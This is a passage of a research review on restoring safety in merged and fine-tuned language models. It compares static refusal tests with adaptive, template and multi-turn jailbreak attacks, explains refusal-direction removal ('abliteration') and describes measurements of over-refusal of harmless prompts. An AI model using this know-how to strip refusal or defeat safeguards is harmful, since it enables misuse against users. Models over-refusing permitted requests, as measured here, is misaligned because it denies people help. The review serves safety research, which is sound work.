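Most of the tests described so far were static. Researchers asked each harmful question once, in fixed words, and scored the answer. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or keep talking. An adaptive attack does this automatically, changing its prompts in response to the model under test. Because refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, a repaired model could pass a static test and still fail when an attacker persists. In August 2026, *When Skills Meet Safety* introduced SkillSafe-Bench, which compares static and adaptive tests on merged models, and SubSafe-Merge, a projection-based repair method.

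### Static scores and attack scores

The researchers merged task vectors from two donors, one at a time, into each of three aligned models. One donor was a copy of the same model with extra maths training. The other was a public "uncensored" copy that other developers had edited so that it mostly stopped refusing. With four merging methods, each at five strengths, this made 120 merged models.

The static test gave each model 400 harmful prompts once. The adaptive test used GCG, an automated search that uses the model's gradients, to attack some of the models on 50 of those prompts. An answer counted as unsafe only if two classifiers both labelled it unsafe, a rule that matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 answers.

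They also tried a set of fixed jailbreak templates, which don't adapt to the model but beat GCG on most of the models tested with both attacks. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to plain prompts and to the template attack, before and after merging in the maths donor.

| Model | Original, plain | Original, templates | Maths merge, plain | Maths merge, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
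| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 76 | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 54 | 14 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 64 | 2 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Gemma looked the safest on plain prompts but was among the least safe under the templates. Llama-3.1-8B's maths merges looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B's on plain prompts, and under the templates they gave unsafe answers only 22 to 24 percent of the time.

Most of this weakness was already in the original models, so a repair that fully restored Gemma to its original state would have a recovery fraction of 100 percent and still leave it vulnerable to the templates.

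The ranking of the models also depends on the attack. Under GCG, the original Gemma gave no unsafe answers and the original Phi-4-mini gave them 28 percent of the time, while the template attack ranked the two in the opposite order. A score from one adaptive attack is therefore not enough to call a model robust.

### How SubSafe-Merge removes part of an update

SubSafe-Merge needs an "abliterated" copy of the original model, with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Many such copies are public, so the method requires no harmful training data. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives a safety vector $s$. For each layer, the researchers computed a singular value decomposition, $s = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, which sorts the directions in $s$ by size. The first $k$ columns of $U$ (normally $k = 8$), written $U_k$, span the safety subspace.

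In a test of whether this subspace affects refusal, removing its strongest direction from the original Qwen model raised the unsafe-response rate from 20 to 64 percent. Scores in maths and general knowledge fell by only a point.

The repair then removes the part of the donor's task vector $\Delta$ that lies in the subspace, and merges the rest:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_o + \lambda\,(I - U_k U_k^{\top})\,\Delta$$

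SubSafe-Merge does almost the reverse of Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of an update that lies in its alignment subspace. In the two-weight model from the first section, Safe LoRA lost the new skill without improving safety in English. SubSafe-Merge would change the same update from $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $(0.8, 0)$, which keeps the skill and fully restores refusal in English. Refusal in Swahili would rise only to 0.6, because the rest of the damage there comes from the part of the update outside the subspace.

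### Before and after projection

The main test merged the uncensored donor into each model at $\lambda = 0.6$, with and without the projection. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | Test | Original | Plain merge | Projected merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Static | 20 | 46 | 18 |
| | Adaptive | 48 | 54 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Static | 17 | 31 | 18 |
| | Adaptive | 22 | 34 | 16 |
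| Mistral-7B | Static | 48 | 59 | 48 |
| | Adaptive | 50 | 68 | 66 |

On the static test, projection recovered 93 to 105 percent of the safety lost in merging. On the adaptive test, the unsafe-response rate fell by 18 points (9 of 50 prompts) in both Qwen and Llama, and by one prompt in Mistral.

The static result is less impressive than it looks. More than 99 percent of the uncensored task vector, measured by squared length, lay inside the safety subspace. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly by construction, because the donor and the model used to find the subspace came from the same recipe. Removing that part leaves an update less than a tenth as long, so the projected merge is nearly the original model and, unsurprisingly, refuses like it and keeps its maths score. The uncensored donor also had no new skill to preserve, so this test couldn't show whether the projection can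 separate damage from skill when one update contains both.

The adaptive results for Qwen probably overstate the benefit. A near-copy of the original should be about as robust as the original, yet its rate of unsafe answers under GCG was 12 points lower. Under the template attack, the original, plain and projected models gave unsafe answers 76, 72 and 76 percent of the time, so projection brought no improvement. SafeMERGE, a related method that drops the whole update from any layer where enough of it lies in the subspace, had an even lower rate under GCG (24 percent) but reached 74 percent under the templates. GCG evidently works less well on some edited models for reasons unrelated to their safety.

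Mistral's result is harder to explain. The researchers attribute its poor performance under adaptive attack to weaknesses in the original model, but those would account for a rate of about 50 percent, and the observed rate was 66 percent. The remaining gap could be due to chance, since a paired test on the same 50 prompts gave a p-value of 0.07.

### The multi-turn test

The researchers also ran Crescendo, a multi-turn escalation attack, against the three Qwen models and counted it as successful if any reply in the conversation was unsafe. It succeeded on 10 of 50 prompts (20 percent) against the original, 7 (14 percent) against the plain merge and 8 (16 percent) against the projected merge. Nine of the ten successes against the original came between the second and tenth turns, so scoring only the first reply would have missed them, and scoring only the last would have missed most.

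With so few prompts, the uncertainty is large. For a success rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, the Wilson 95 percent interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With $\hat p = 0.16$ and $n = 50$, this interval runs from about 8 to 29 percent. If we treat the tests on the original and projected models as independent, the projected model could be from 19 points safer to 11 points less safe. The test rules out a large increase in multi-turn risk under this attack, but not a moderate one.

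This test also can't show that projection restores safety in conversation, because the plain merge did slightly better than the original, leaving no measured loss to restore. The attack was also weak. When the researchers asked the plain merge the same 50 questions directly, it gave unsafe answers to 52 percent of them, nearly four times as many as under the multi-turn attack. They ran the attack with a model of only three billion parameters, which they note lowered its success rate. A stronger attacker might have found differences between the three models.

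### Damage outside the subspace

SubSafe-Merge can repair only damage that lies in its subspace. The paper tested this limit by merging other donors into Qwen2.5-7B, whose original static rate was 20 percent.

| Donor | Share of update in subspace | Plain merge, static | Projected merge, static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, same recipe | 99% | 46 | 18 |
| Uncensored, different recipe | 32% | 62 | 42 |
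| Harmless instructions (Alpaca) | 3.4% | 28 | 29 |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.1% | 47 | 45 |

The last donor's makers had trained it to comply with harmful requests instead of removing a direction from its weights. It did as much damage as the first donor, but projection recovered only 7 percent of the loss. Its rate under adaptive attack fell only from 62 to 60 percent.

The Alpaca donor is the most relevant to restoration because its damage came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. It is the only test in the study that resembles the accidental damage other repairs try to undo. Projection recovered none of the loss, though the loss was only eight points, so this isn't a demanding test.

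The overlap is also a poor indicator that a model is unsafe. Of six public uncensored versions of Qwen, five gave unsafe answers to at least 42 percent of the static prompts, and their overlap with the subspace ranged from 0.1 to 99 percent. A developer who took low overlap as evidence that a donor was safe would have accepted two of the five.

### Whether safety has its own subspace

These failures fit an argument that Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) made a year earlier in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. For five Llama and Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters, they built candidate safety subspaces from the difference between each base model and its aligned version, and separately from training on safe answers alone.

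They then fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80 percent maths problems and 20 percent harmful examples, and removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths skill fell together, whereas removing a subspace specific to safety should have reduced harmfulness more. Fine-tuning had raised Qwen2.5-3B's maths score from 61 to 73 percent and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. One projected version kept a third of the maths gain and about two-fifths of the added harm.

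Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different updates. The update from harmful data overlapped more with the update from maths data than with the reverse of alignment training. They conclude that the strongest directions in alignment are simply those in which any training has a large effect.

In SkillSafe-Bench, 0.1 percent of the maths donor's update lay in the safety subspace, which has eight directions. That is roughly what chance would produce, so it doesn't show that maths training doesn't affect safety. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a random update would have about 0.2 percent of its squared length in any eight of them.

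The two studies also defined their subspaces differently. Alignment teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse, so Ponkshe and colleagues' subspaces contained useful directions. Abliteration changes little except refusal, and its subspace is effectively a single direction, since $k = 1$ repaired Qwen as well as $k = 8$. Both findings can be right if a narrow direction in the weights controls refusal and has little to do with maths, while most fine-tuning damages safety through other changes. In that case, a projection built from one direction would repair deliberate refusal removal well but accidental damage badly.

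Ponkshe and colleagues' results also don't rule out restoring safety by editing weights, because an edit may work without locating safety in the weights. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) used only a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, with no safety data, to recover abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. On three separate measures, the edit also restored safety lost to benign fine-tuning.

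### How well one answer predicts a conversation

Studies of unrepaired models show that single-turn tests can be misleading. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 closed models from five companies with about 2,000 single prompts per model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. Claude Opus 4.5 had an unsafe-response rate of 2.2 percent on single prompts and 11.2 percent in conversations. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 2.7 and 24.7 percent, and for Gemini 3 Pro 18.1 and 73.4 percent. But the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was 35 percentage points lower in conversations than on single prompts. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models.

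The single prompts and the conversations used different attacks, so conversation length can't explain the whole difference. Model settings also matter, as turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 45 percentage points. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by Cisco researchers, tested eight open-weight models, the kind that people can repair by editing weights. Cisco reports that multi-turn attacks on those models succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks.

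In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) held the harmful goal fixed and varied only the length of the conversation. They had each of three open models talk to another copy of itself that kept pursuing the goal. The share of safe replies was 85 to 100 percent at the start, 38 to 61 percent by the sixth reply, and 15 to 44 percent by the fifty-first.

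The attacking copy's messages became less openly harmful in later turns, but the replies kept getting less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions remain in the conversation and make further ones more likely. The evidence for this is indirect, because a harmless-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful goal. They used only two harmful prompts and one automatic judge.

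### Whether single-turn training carries over

The repairs in earlier sections mostly got their safety from single questions and answers, so it matters whether such training also helps in conversation. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and an unsafe answer. The training data contained no conversations. They compared several training methods on seven multi-turn attacks, and the table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

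| Model | Original | Supervised training | DPO | W-DOOR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 27.3 |

Supervised training on the safe answers and direct preference optimisation (DPO) made little difference. W-DOOR, which gives some words in an answer more weight than others, helped somewhat on two models. On Qwen, it cut the success rates of two single-turn attacks from 7.0 to 3.5 percent and from 5.8 to 1.1 percent, but reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by only about a ninth. A developer who tested only single prompts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

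The TRACE method worked much better with the same data. It credits early words in a safe answer for the refusal that follows, and it lowers the probability of selected words in the unsafe answer. Single-turn data can therefore improve safety in multi-turn conversations, but the result depends heavily on the training method. TRACE also raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama refused from 5.5 to 17.2 percent.

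The table above omits some of the paper's figures because they look unreliable. All seven multi-turn rates for the original Qwen-3.5-27B are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, and several results for three other training methods repeat exactly between models.

In models that take images, safety gains from single-turn training carry over only partly to conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL models trained on two single-turn safety datasets, TIS and SPA-VL. Their safety scores were 40 to 50 points lower in conversations than on single prompts, which the paper describes as a collapse. But the untrained models' scores were also 32 to 36 points lower, and the two tests had different pass marks. The trained models' gain over the untrained ones was 45 to 60 percent as large in conversations as on single prompts. A third method, MMDPO, raised the smaller model's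 score by 11.7 points on single prompts but by almost nothing in conversations.

Training on conversations was more effective. It raised the smaller model's conversational safety score from 12.6 to 41.6, compared with 21.8 after the same kind of training on single prompts. Training on conversations also improved safety on single prompts. *MUSE* (2025) reports that multi-turn training improved single-turn safety in text models too. Llama3-8B's failure rate on a single-turn multilingual attack fell from 80.0 to 42.5 percent after training against multi-turn attacks.

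None of these studies built a safety vector from conversations. Their results suggest that doing so is worth trying, because a vector built from single questions may do little to keep a model safe over several turns.

### Ordinary long conversations

All the multi-turn tests above involved someone trying to get a harmful answer. In an ordinary long conversation, a user may ask for advice over dozens of messages and reach a dangerous subject without intending to. A repair that resists a persistent attacker would probably help here too, but it can fail differently, because an ordinary user may follow up on a slightly too permissive answer rather than adapt to refusals as an attacker does.

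*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, comes closer to this situation. It found that repeated follow-up questions gradually weakened some models' answers on subjects such as self-harm, health and family, while answers to benign prompts were generally more stable.

Even without any gradual weakening, a small residual rate adds up. If each reply in a sensitive conversation has an independent 2 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 is

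$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

None of the repair studies covered so far measured a restored model's safety over an ordinary long conversation. The chat-vector experiment only asked a model to remember one harmless phrase. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested restored models against adaptive attacks as well as fixed harmful prompts, but both imitate someone seeking a harmful answer. A direct test would be to hold the same harmless conversation with the original, fine-tuned and restored models, and make the same harmful request after one, ten and fifty turns.

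## Whether refusal-rate benchmarks can reveal uneven coverage

Researchers usually evaluate a repair with a refusal-rate benchmark, which measures the share of a fixed list of harmful requests that the model refuses. The benchmark can reveal uneven coverage if researchers run it separately in each setting and can reliably tell whether the model refused there. Most papers on restoration run it in only one setting.

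### What five repair papers tested

Hsu and colleagues' Safe LoRA and four later repair methods are reasonably representative of common practice. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses Safe LoRA's similarity threshold to find layers that fine-tuning has pushed away from the alignment subspace, then blends them with layers from a safety-tuned adapter. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds back a safety vector, as RESTA does, but keeps only the part lying in the directions that harmful prompts activate most. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to find a change to the LoRA weights that makes harmful answers less likely and does little damage to the skill learned in fine-tuning. SPECTRA (Chhabra and colleagues) strengthens the original model's refusal direction in selected weight matrices.

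| Paper | Harmful prompts | Language | Turns | Tools | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 330, probably HEx-PHI | English | 1 | None | List of refusal phrases |
| Djuhera and colleagues | HEx-PHI (330) and DirectHarm | English | 1 | None | Llama Guard 3, checked against ShieldGemma |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdvBench (520), HarmfulQA (196), CatQA (550) | English | 1 | None | Llama Guard 3 |
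| Bach and colleagues | AdvBench (382 of the 520) | English | 1 | None | Llama Guard 3 and human review |
| Chhabra and colleagues | AdvBench (first 100), plus medical, legal (201) and financial (142) requests | English | 1 | None | Refusal phrases, HarmBench classifier, GPT-3.5 |

None of these tests could have detected that a repair failed in Swahili, on an image, in a tool call or after ten turns. Some of the prompts concern cybercrime, but nobody ran the code the models wrote. Chhabra and colleagues tested their models in multi-turn conversations, but scored skills such as memory and following earlier instructions, not safety.

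Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 50,000 Chinese medical dialogues and then repaired them. They did not run a safety test in a second language or report safety scores by language, even though CatQA already had a Chinese version.

### How a pooled score hides a gap

Adding prompts from other settings helps only if the paper reports their scores separately. Suppose 90 percent of a benchmark's prompts are in English and 10 percent are in other languages. A repair lowers the unsafe-response rate from 30 to 3 percent in English and from 55 to 50 percent in the others. The pooled rates before and after are

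$$0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 55 = 32.5, \qquad 0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 50 = 7.7$$

A paper that gave only the pooled score could truthfully report that unsafe answers fell by three-quarters, even though half of the non-English requests still succeeded. Even if every non-English request succeeded, the pooled rate after the repair would be only 12.7 percent. If English and the other languages had equal weight, the rate would fall from 42.5 to 26.5 percent, a smaller proportional drop that still doesn't show where the problem is.

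Pooling results can hide large differences even among single English questions. The next table gives the percentage of answers that Zhou and colleagues counted as refusals. The last column averages these percentages, weighted by the number of prompts. "Safety examples" is a baseline with safety examples mixed into the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Method | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CatQA | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
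| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | None | 9 | 50 | 19 | 20 |
| | Safety examples | 78 | 54 | 13 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Yahoo questions | None | 4 | 49 | 12 | 14 |
| | Safety examples | 87 | 51 | 15 | 50 |
| | RESTA | 33 | 86 | 62 | 54 |

For Qwen, the pooled refusal rate more than doubled while the rate on CatQA fell. For Llama, the safety examples and RESTA have similar pooled scores but nearly opposite strengths. The safety examples would look much better if only AdvBench were used, and RESTA would look better if only CatQA were used.

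### Tests that start at zero

A test can also miss a repair's effect because the fine-tuned model already passes it. This is a floor effect, and SPECTRA provides a clear example. The method changes a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

where $r$ is the original model's refusal direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the output directions that harmful prompts activate most. If the layer's old output was $h = Wx$, its new output is

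$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r$$

The edit should therefore push harder towards refusal when the output looks like what harmful prompts produce. Chhabra and colleagues describe this edit as low-rank, though for the medical Llama they kept 2,096 of 4,096 directions. They also tried a full-matrix version without $\Pi$, which has the same formula as Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter.

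They applied the low-rank version to three public versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat that other developers had fine-tuned. The table gives unsafe-response rates before and after the repair. TAP and GPTFuzz are automated attacks, like GCG. Altered decoding changes how the model picks its next word.

| Test | Medical | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AdvBench requests | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| GCG | 31 → 6 | 66 → 43 | 62 → 47 |
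| TAP | 22 → 0 | 58 → 0 | 28 → 0 |
| GPTFuzz | 8.8 → 0 | 15 → 13 | 7.8 → 7.8 |
| Altered decoding | 18.4 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 23.2 | 29 → 29 |
| Harmful requests in the model's own field | 28.8 → 11.6 | 17.0 → 6.5 | 8.5 → 7.0 |

On plain requests, none of the three models appeared to need a repair, because their scores could not go any lower. Under GCG attack, the medical model gave unsafe answers 31 percent of the time. The full-matrix edit cut that to 4 percent and the low-rank version to 6 percent, but neither improvement was visible in the plain AdvBench score.

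The medical model gave unsafe answers to 28.8 percent of plainly worded harmful medical requests, so its weakness would have been visible without an attack. A more relevant list of prompts can therefore avoid the floor effect as well as an attack can, usually with less effort.

Chhabra and colleagues did not report results for the original Llama, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could account for most of the medical model's 31 percent under GCG, or the original Llama could have scored about the same.

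Bach and colleagues tested all three checkpoints with plain requests and with a prefilling attack, which starts the model's answer with four tokens that are not part of a refusal. The table shows each checkpoint's unsafe-response rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.4 | 25.5 | 3.0 | 93% |
| Prefilling attack | 47.4 | 78.4 | 63.0 | 50% |

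The repair appeared to restore nearly all of the lost safety on the plain test, but only half of it under the attack, which used the same 382 requests. Refusal depends heavily on an answer's first few tokens, so the repair may have restored the usual opening of a refusal more fully than the model's ability to refuse without it.

### How judge error distorts the comparison

Even separate scores for each setting can mislead if the judge makes more mistakes in some settings than in others. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true unsafe-response rate is $u$, the judge will report on average

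$$q = Se \cdot u + (1 - Sp)(1 - u)$$

The first term counts the unsafe answers it catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose a judge works well in English but misses most harmful answers in Swahili:

| Language | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 95% | 95% | 23% |
| Swahili | 40% | 40% | 95% | 19% |

The model is twice as unsafe in Swahili, but the reported scores make it look slightly safer there. If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

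$$u = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For Swahili, the corrected rate is $(0.19 - 0.05)/0.35 = 0.40$. But dividing by 0.35 also makes any random error in the reported rate almost three times as large.

Judge error affects the three meanings of "even" differently. It can move the residual rate up or down, as in the example. It multiplies every drop by $Se + Sp - 1$, so a true drop of 20 points would appear as 18 points in English and 7 in Swahili. In the recovery fraction, this factor cancels out of the numerator and denominator. That may be why the two judges of Shin and Hwang's Swahili answers disagreed more about the residual rate than about the share of safety that merging passed on.

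The judge's errors cancel out only if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on all three checkpoints. That is a risky assumption when fine-tuning or a repair changes how a model writes, for example by making it mix languages or write broken sentences.

### Keyword rules and incoherent answers

The simplest judge is a keyword rule like Hsu and colleagues' list of refusal phrases. An English list would count a clear refusal in Swahili as a harmful answer. It would also count an answer as safe if the model apologised and then gave harmful instructions.

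Incoherent text usually contains no refusal phrase, so a keyword rule counts it as unsafe. A classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" will probably call the same text safe, because it gives no harmful help. If a repair left a model writing incoherent Swahili, the keyword rule could therefore score the repair as a complete failure and the classifier could score it as a complete success.

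Zhou and colleagues used a classifier with only those two labels and reported the share of safe answers as a refusal rate, so a harmless or meaningless reply counts as a refusal. This may explain why the unrepaired Llama in the earlier table had a refusal rate of 49 percent on HarmfulQA but only 4 percent on AdvBench. It probably gave harmless answers to many of HarmfulQA's questions rather than refusing them.

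It helps to read some of the answers as well as score them. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) trained two small models for a comparison across languages. Many of the Korean answers were fragments with broken word spacing, so they dropped Korean from that comparison. A safe-or-unsafe score alone might have made those models look very safe in Korean.

They also compared their main automatic judge, GPT-5-mini, with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese at picking the more helpful of two answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. They also translated Chinese, Korean and Thai answers into English and judged them again. The scores moved by at most seven percentage points and hardly changed on average.

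These results are encouraging, but Korean and Chinese have far more training text than Swahili or Bengali, and a judge that recognises helpful answers may not recognise harmful ones. Human checks of Shin and Hwang's safety judges found much weaker agreement in Swahili than in Korean. Researchers therefore need to check a judge in every language and every other setting where they use it.

### Refusal without recognition of harm

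A model can refuse most harmful requests and still lose another safety skill. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, July 2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Harm level correct | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
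|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP merge | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

All four merges kept most of the refusal and lost nearly all of the grading skill. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, so they did not directly oppose each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, partly because it was trained on 262,000 examples rather than 9,000. Averaging the two therefore preserved mostly the refusal training.

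Unequal amounts of data can't be the whole explanation. When Choudhary and colleagues repeated the experiment with 9,000 examples for each skill, three of the four merged models still graded at most 10.5 percent of prompts correctly. The fourth, made with DARE-TIES, graded 20 percent correctly but refused only 29.2 percent of attacks.

The researchers describe this as refusal overwriting recognition, which probably goes too far. Random guessing among four levels would be right about a quarter of the time if the levels were equally common. Scores below 1 percent suggest that the merged models often gave no valid grade, perhaps because they refused. The undamaged original model also scored only 0.3 percent. The merged models may still represent how harmful a prompt is, as Cao and colleagues found in models that had lost refusal. Even so, a clinic could not rely on a merged model to sort messages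 by risk, and a refusal benchmark would not reveal this problem.

The experiment used one small model and one pair of skills, so the same collapse may not occur elsewhere. But it is a plausible danger for delta re-injection, where a long safety vector could overwhelm a short task vector. Scaling the two vectors to the same length before merging would be a simple test of that explanation.

### Usefulness lost in some languages more than others

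A model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Chhabra and colleagues gave 1,000 ordinary instructions to models repaired or steered by six methods and measured how much more often they refused. Activation addition, which adds the refusal direction while the model runs, raised refusals by an average of 94 points. SafeMERGE raised them by 15 points, ROSI by 7.5 and SPECTRA by 0.2. The researchers ran the competing methods themselves and may have tuned them less carefully than their own, but a 94-point increase is too large to dismiss for that reason.

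Ordinary instructions are an easy control, however, because few of them sound dangerous. In August 2026, Yoon and colleagues proposed a measure called Safety Cost that uses harmless prompts that sound harmful. They compared each aligned model with an abliterated copy, which served as the unaligned model. For a language $L$,

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{the unaligned model's answer is more helpful} \mid L)$$

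The judge saw both answers in both orders, and ties counted as half. The test used 100 prompts per language from each of three over-refusal benchmarks. The table gives percentages for Gemma-3-27B, with unsafe-response rates from MultiJail and the last column from the hardest of the three over-refusal benchmarks.

| Language | Unsafe answers | Safety Cost | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
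| English | 5.4 | 17.5 | 22 |
| Chinese | 7.9 | 33.6 | 37 |
| Vietnamese | 8.3 | 37.6 | 53 |
| Arabic | 8.3 | 36.9 | 46 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 37.6 | 33 |
| Thai | 3.5 | 38.6 | 41 |

Gemma looks almost equally safe in all six languages if we count only unsafe answers, but its Safety Cost is about twice as high in the five non-English languages as in English.

More frequent refusals explain only part of this difference. On the standard version of the same benchmark, Gemma refused 1 percent of harmless prompts in English and 5 to 8 percent in the other languages, a gap of at most seven points. The gap in Safety Cost on those prompts was 17 to 26 points. When both models answered, the judge most often preferred one answer because it was more practical or more comprehensive, and a count of refusals would miss that kind of loss.

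The name "Safety Cost" is somewhat misleading, because the judge preferred the aligned Gemma in every language, though by a smaller margin outside English. A score of 50 means the two models are equally helpful. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Gemma's average score on general tests by about four points, so the abliterated copy only approximates Gemma without safety training.

Yoon and colleagues checked whether this affected the gap between languages. Gemma's average gap from English was 19.3 points on sensitive-sounding prompts and 6.2 on ordinary harmless ones. Comparing only answers of similar length reduced the 19.3-point gap to 13.3. Most of the gap therefore seems specific to sensitive-sounding prompts, and some of it reflects differences in length.

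The pattern also varies by model. The average gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.6 for Llama-3.3-70B and −10.3 for Qwen3-32B, where English lost the most usefulness. These figures support measuring usefulness separately in each language, but not the paper's statement that non-English users "consistently" lose more of it.

None of the five repair papers did this. The same measure would work well for restoration if researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the restored one. In each language, the share of harmless prompts on which the judge prefers the fine-tuned model would measure how much usefulness the repair removed.

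### What an adequate test would include

A test of even coverage would need several parts:

1. *Three checkpoints in every setting.* For images, the original would have to be an aligned model that already accepts them.
2. *Matched requests.* Researchers would write each harmful request as an English question, a question in another language, a coding job, an image prompt, a tool task and a conversation. Native speakers would check the translations and add some harms that English speakers are unlikely to think of.
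3. *Scoring that suits the setting.* For tools, they would record what the model did as well as what it wrote, and for code they would run the program in isolation. Incoherent answers would have their own label.
4. *A validated judge.* People would label a sample of answers from each checkpoint in each setting. The sample would need enough unsafe answers to estimate sensitivity, so a random sample from a model that is nearly always safe would not be enough.
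5. *Harmless controls.* Each setting would include ordinary requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, scored for usefulness as well as refusal.
6. *A harder version.* At least one attack in each setting would help where plain requests produce a score near zero.
7. *Separate results with intervals.* The paper would report every setting on its own, including the worst one.

The number of prompts matters as well. To tell an unsafe-response rate $p_1$ from another rate $p_2$, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent power), each group needs about

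$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For 10 and 20 percent this gives $7.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 196$, or about 200 prompts per group. With 100 prompts per group, the chance of detecting the difference is about even. Distinguishing 10 from 15 percent takes about 680 per group. If the judge had the error rates of the Swahili example, even comparing 10 and 20 percent would take about 1,170 per group, because the reported rates would be only 3.5 points apart.

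Comparing how much a repair lowers the rate of unsafe answers in two languages takes more prompts than comparing two rates. Suppose the rate falls from 45 to 15 percent in English and from 50 to 30 percent in Swahili. Detecting the ten-point difference between these drops would take about 650 prompts in each of the four groups (each language before and after the repair) if the groups were independent. Using the same requests in all four groups should reduce that number. Several rewordings of one request would provide less information than the same number of different requests.

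Small samples affect the existing results too. The repaired finance model's unsafe-response rate on financial requests fell from 8.5 to 7.0 percent, a difference of two prompts out of 142. A score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7 percent, using the Wilson interval.

The full test would run 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests on three checkpoints in six settings, for a total of 7,200 answers or tool runs, not counting any attacks. Having people label 100 answers from each checkpoint in each setting would add 1,800 judgements, which would probably be the most expensive part.

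### The case for simple benchmarks

Simple benchmarks are worth keeping because they take little computing time. A benchmark might run 100 fixed prompts, whereas Chhabra and colleagues ran the GCG attack three times, for 500 search steps each. Fixed lists also allow wider comparisons. Djuhera and colleagues tested five defences on eight fine-tuned models and tried many thresholds and merging weights, which would have been much harder if each test had required an attack or a human judge.

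Fixed public lists also make it easier to compare repairs from different papers, if the papers use the same judge and prompts. This advantage weakens as researchers tune their methods on the same lists. Djuhera and colleagues identified their best thresholds using DirectHarm, one of the two lists they reported results on. Chhabra and colleagues drew some of the prompts for their refusal direction from AdvBench, so their test may have included some of the same prompts.

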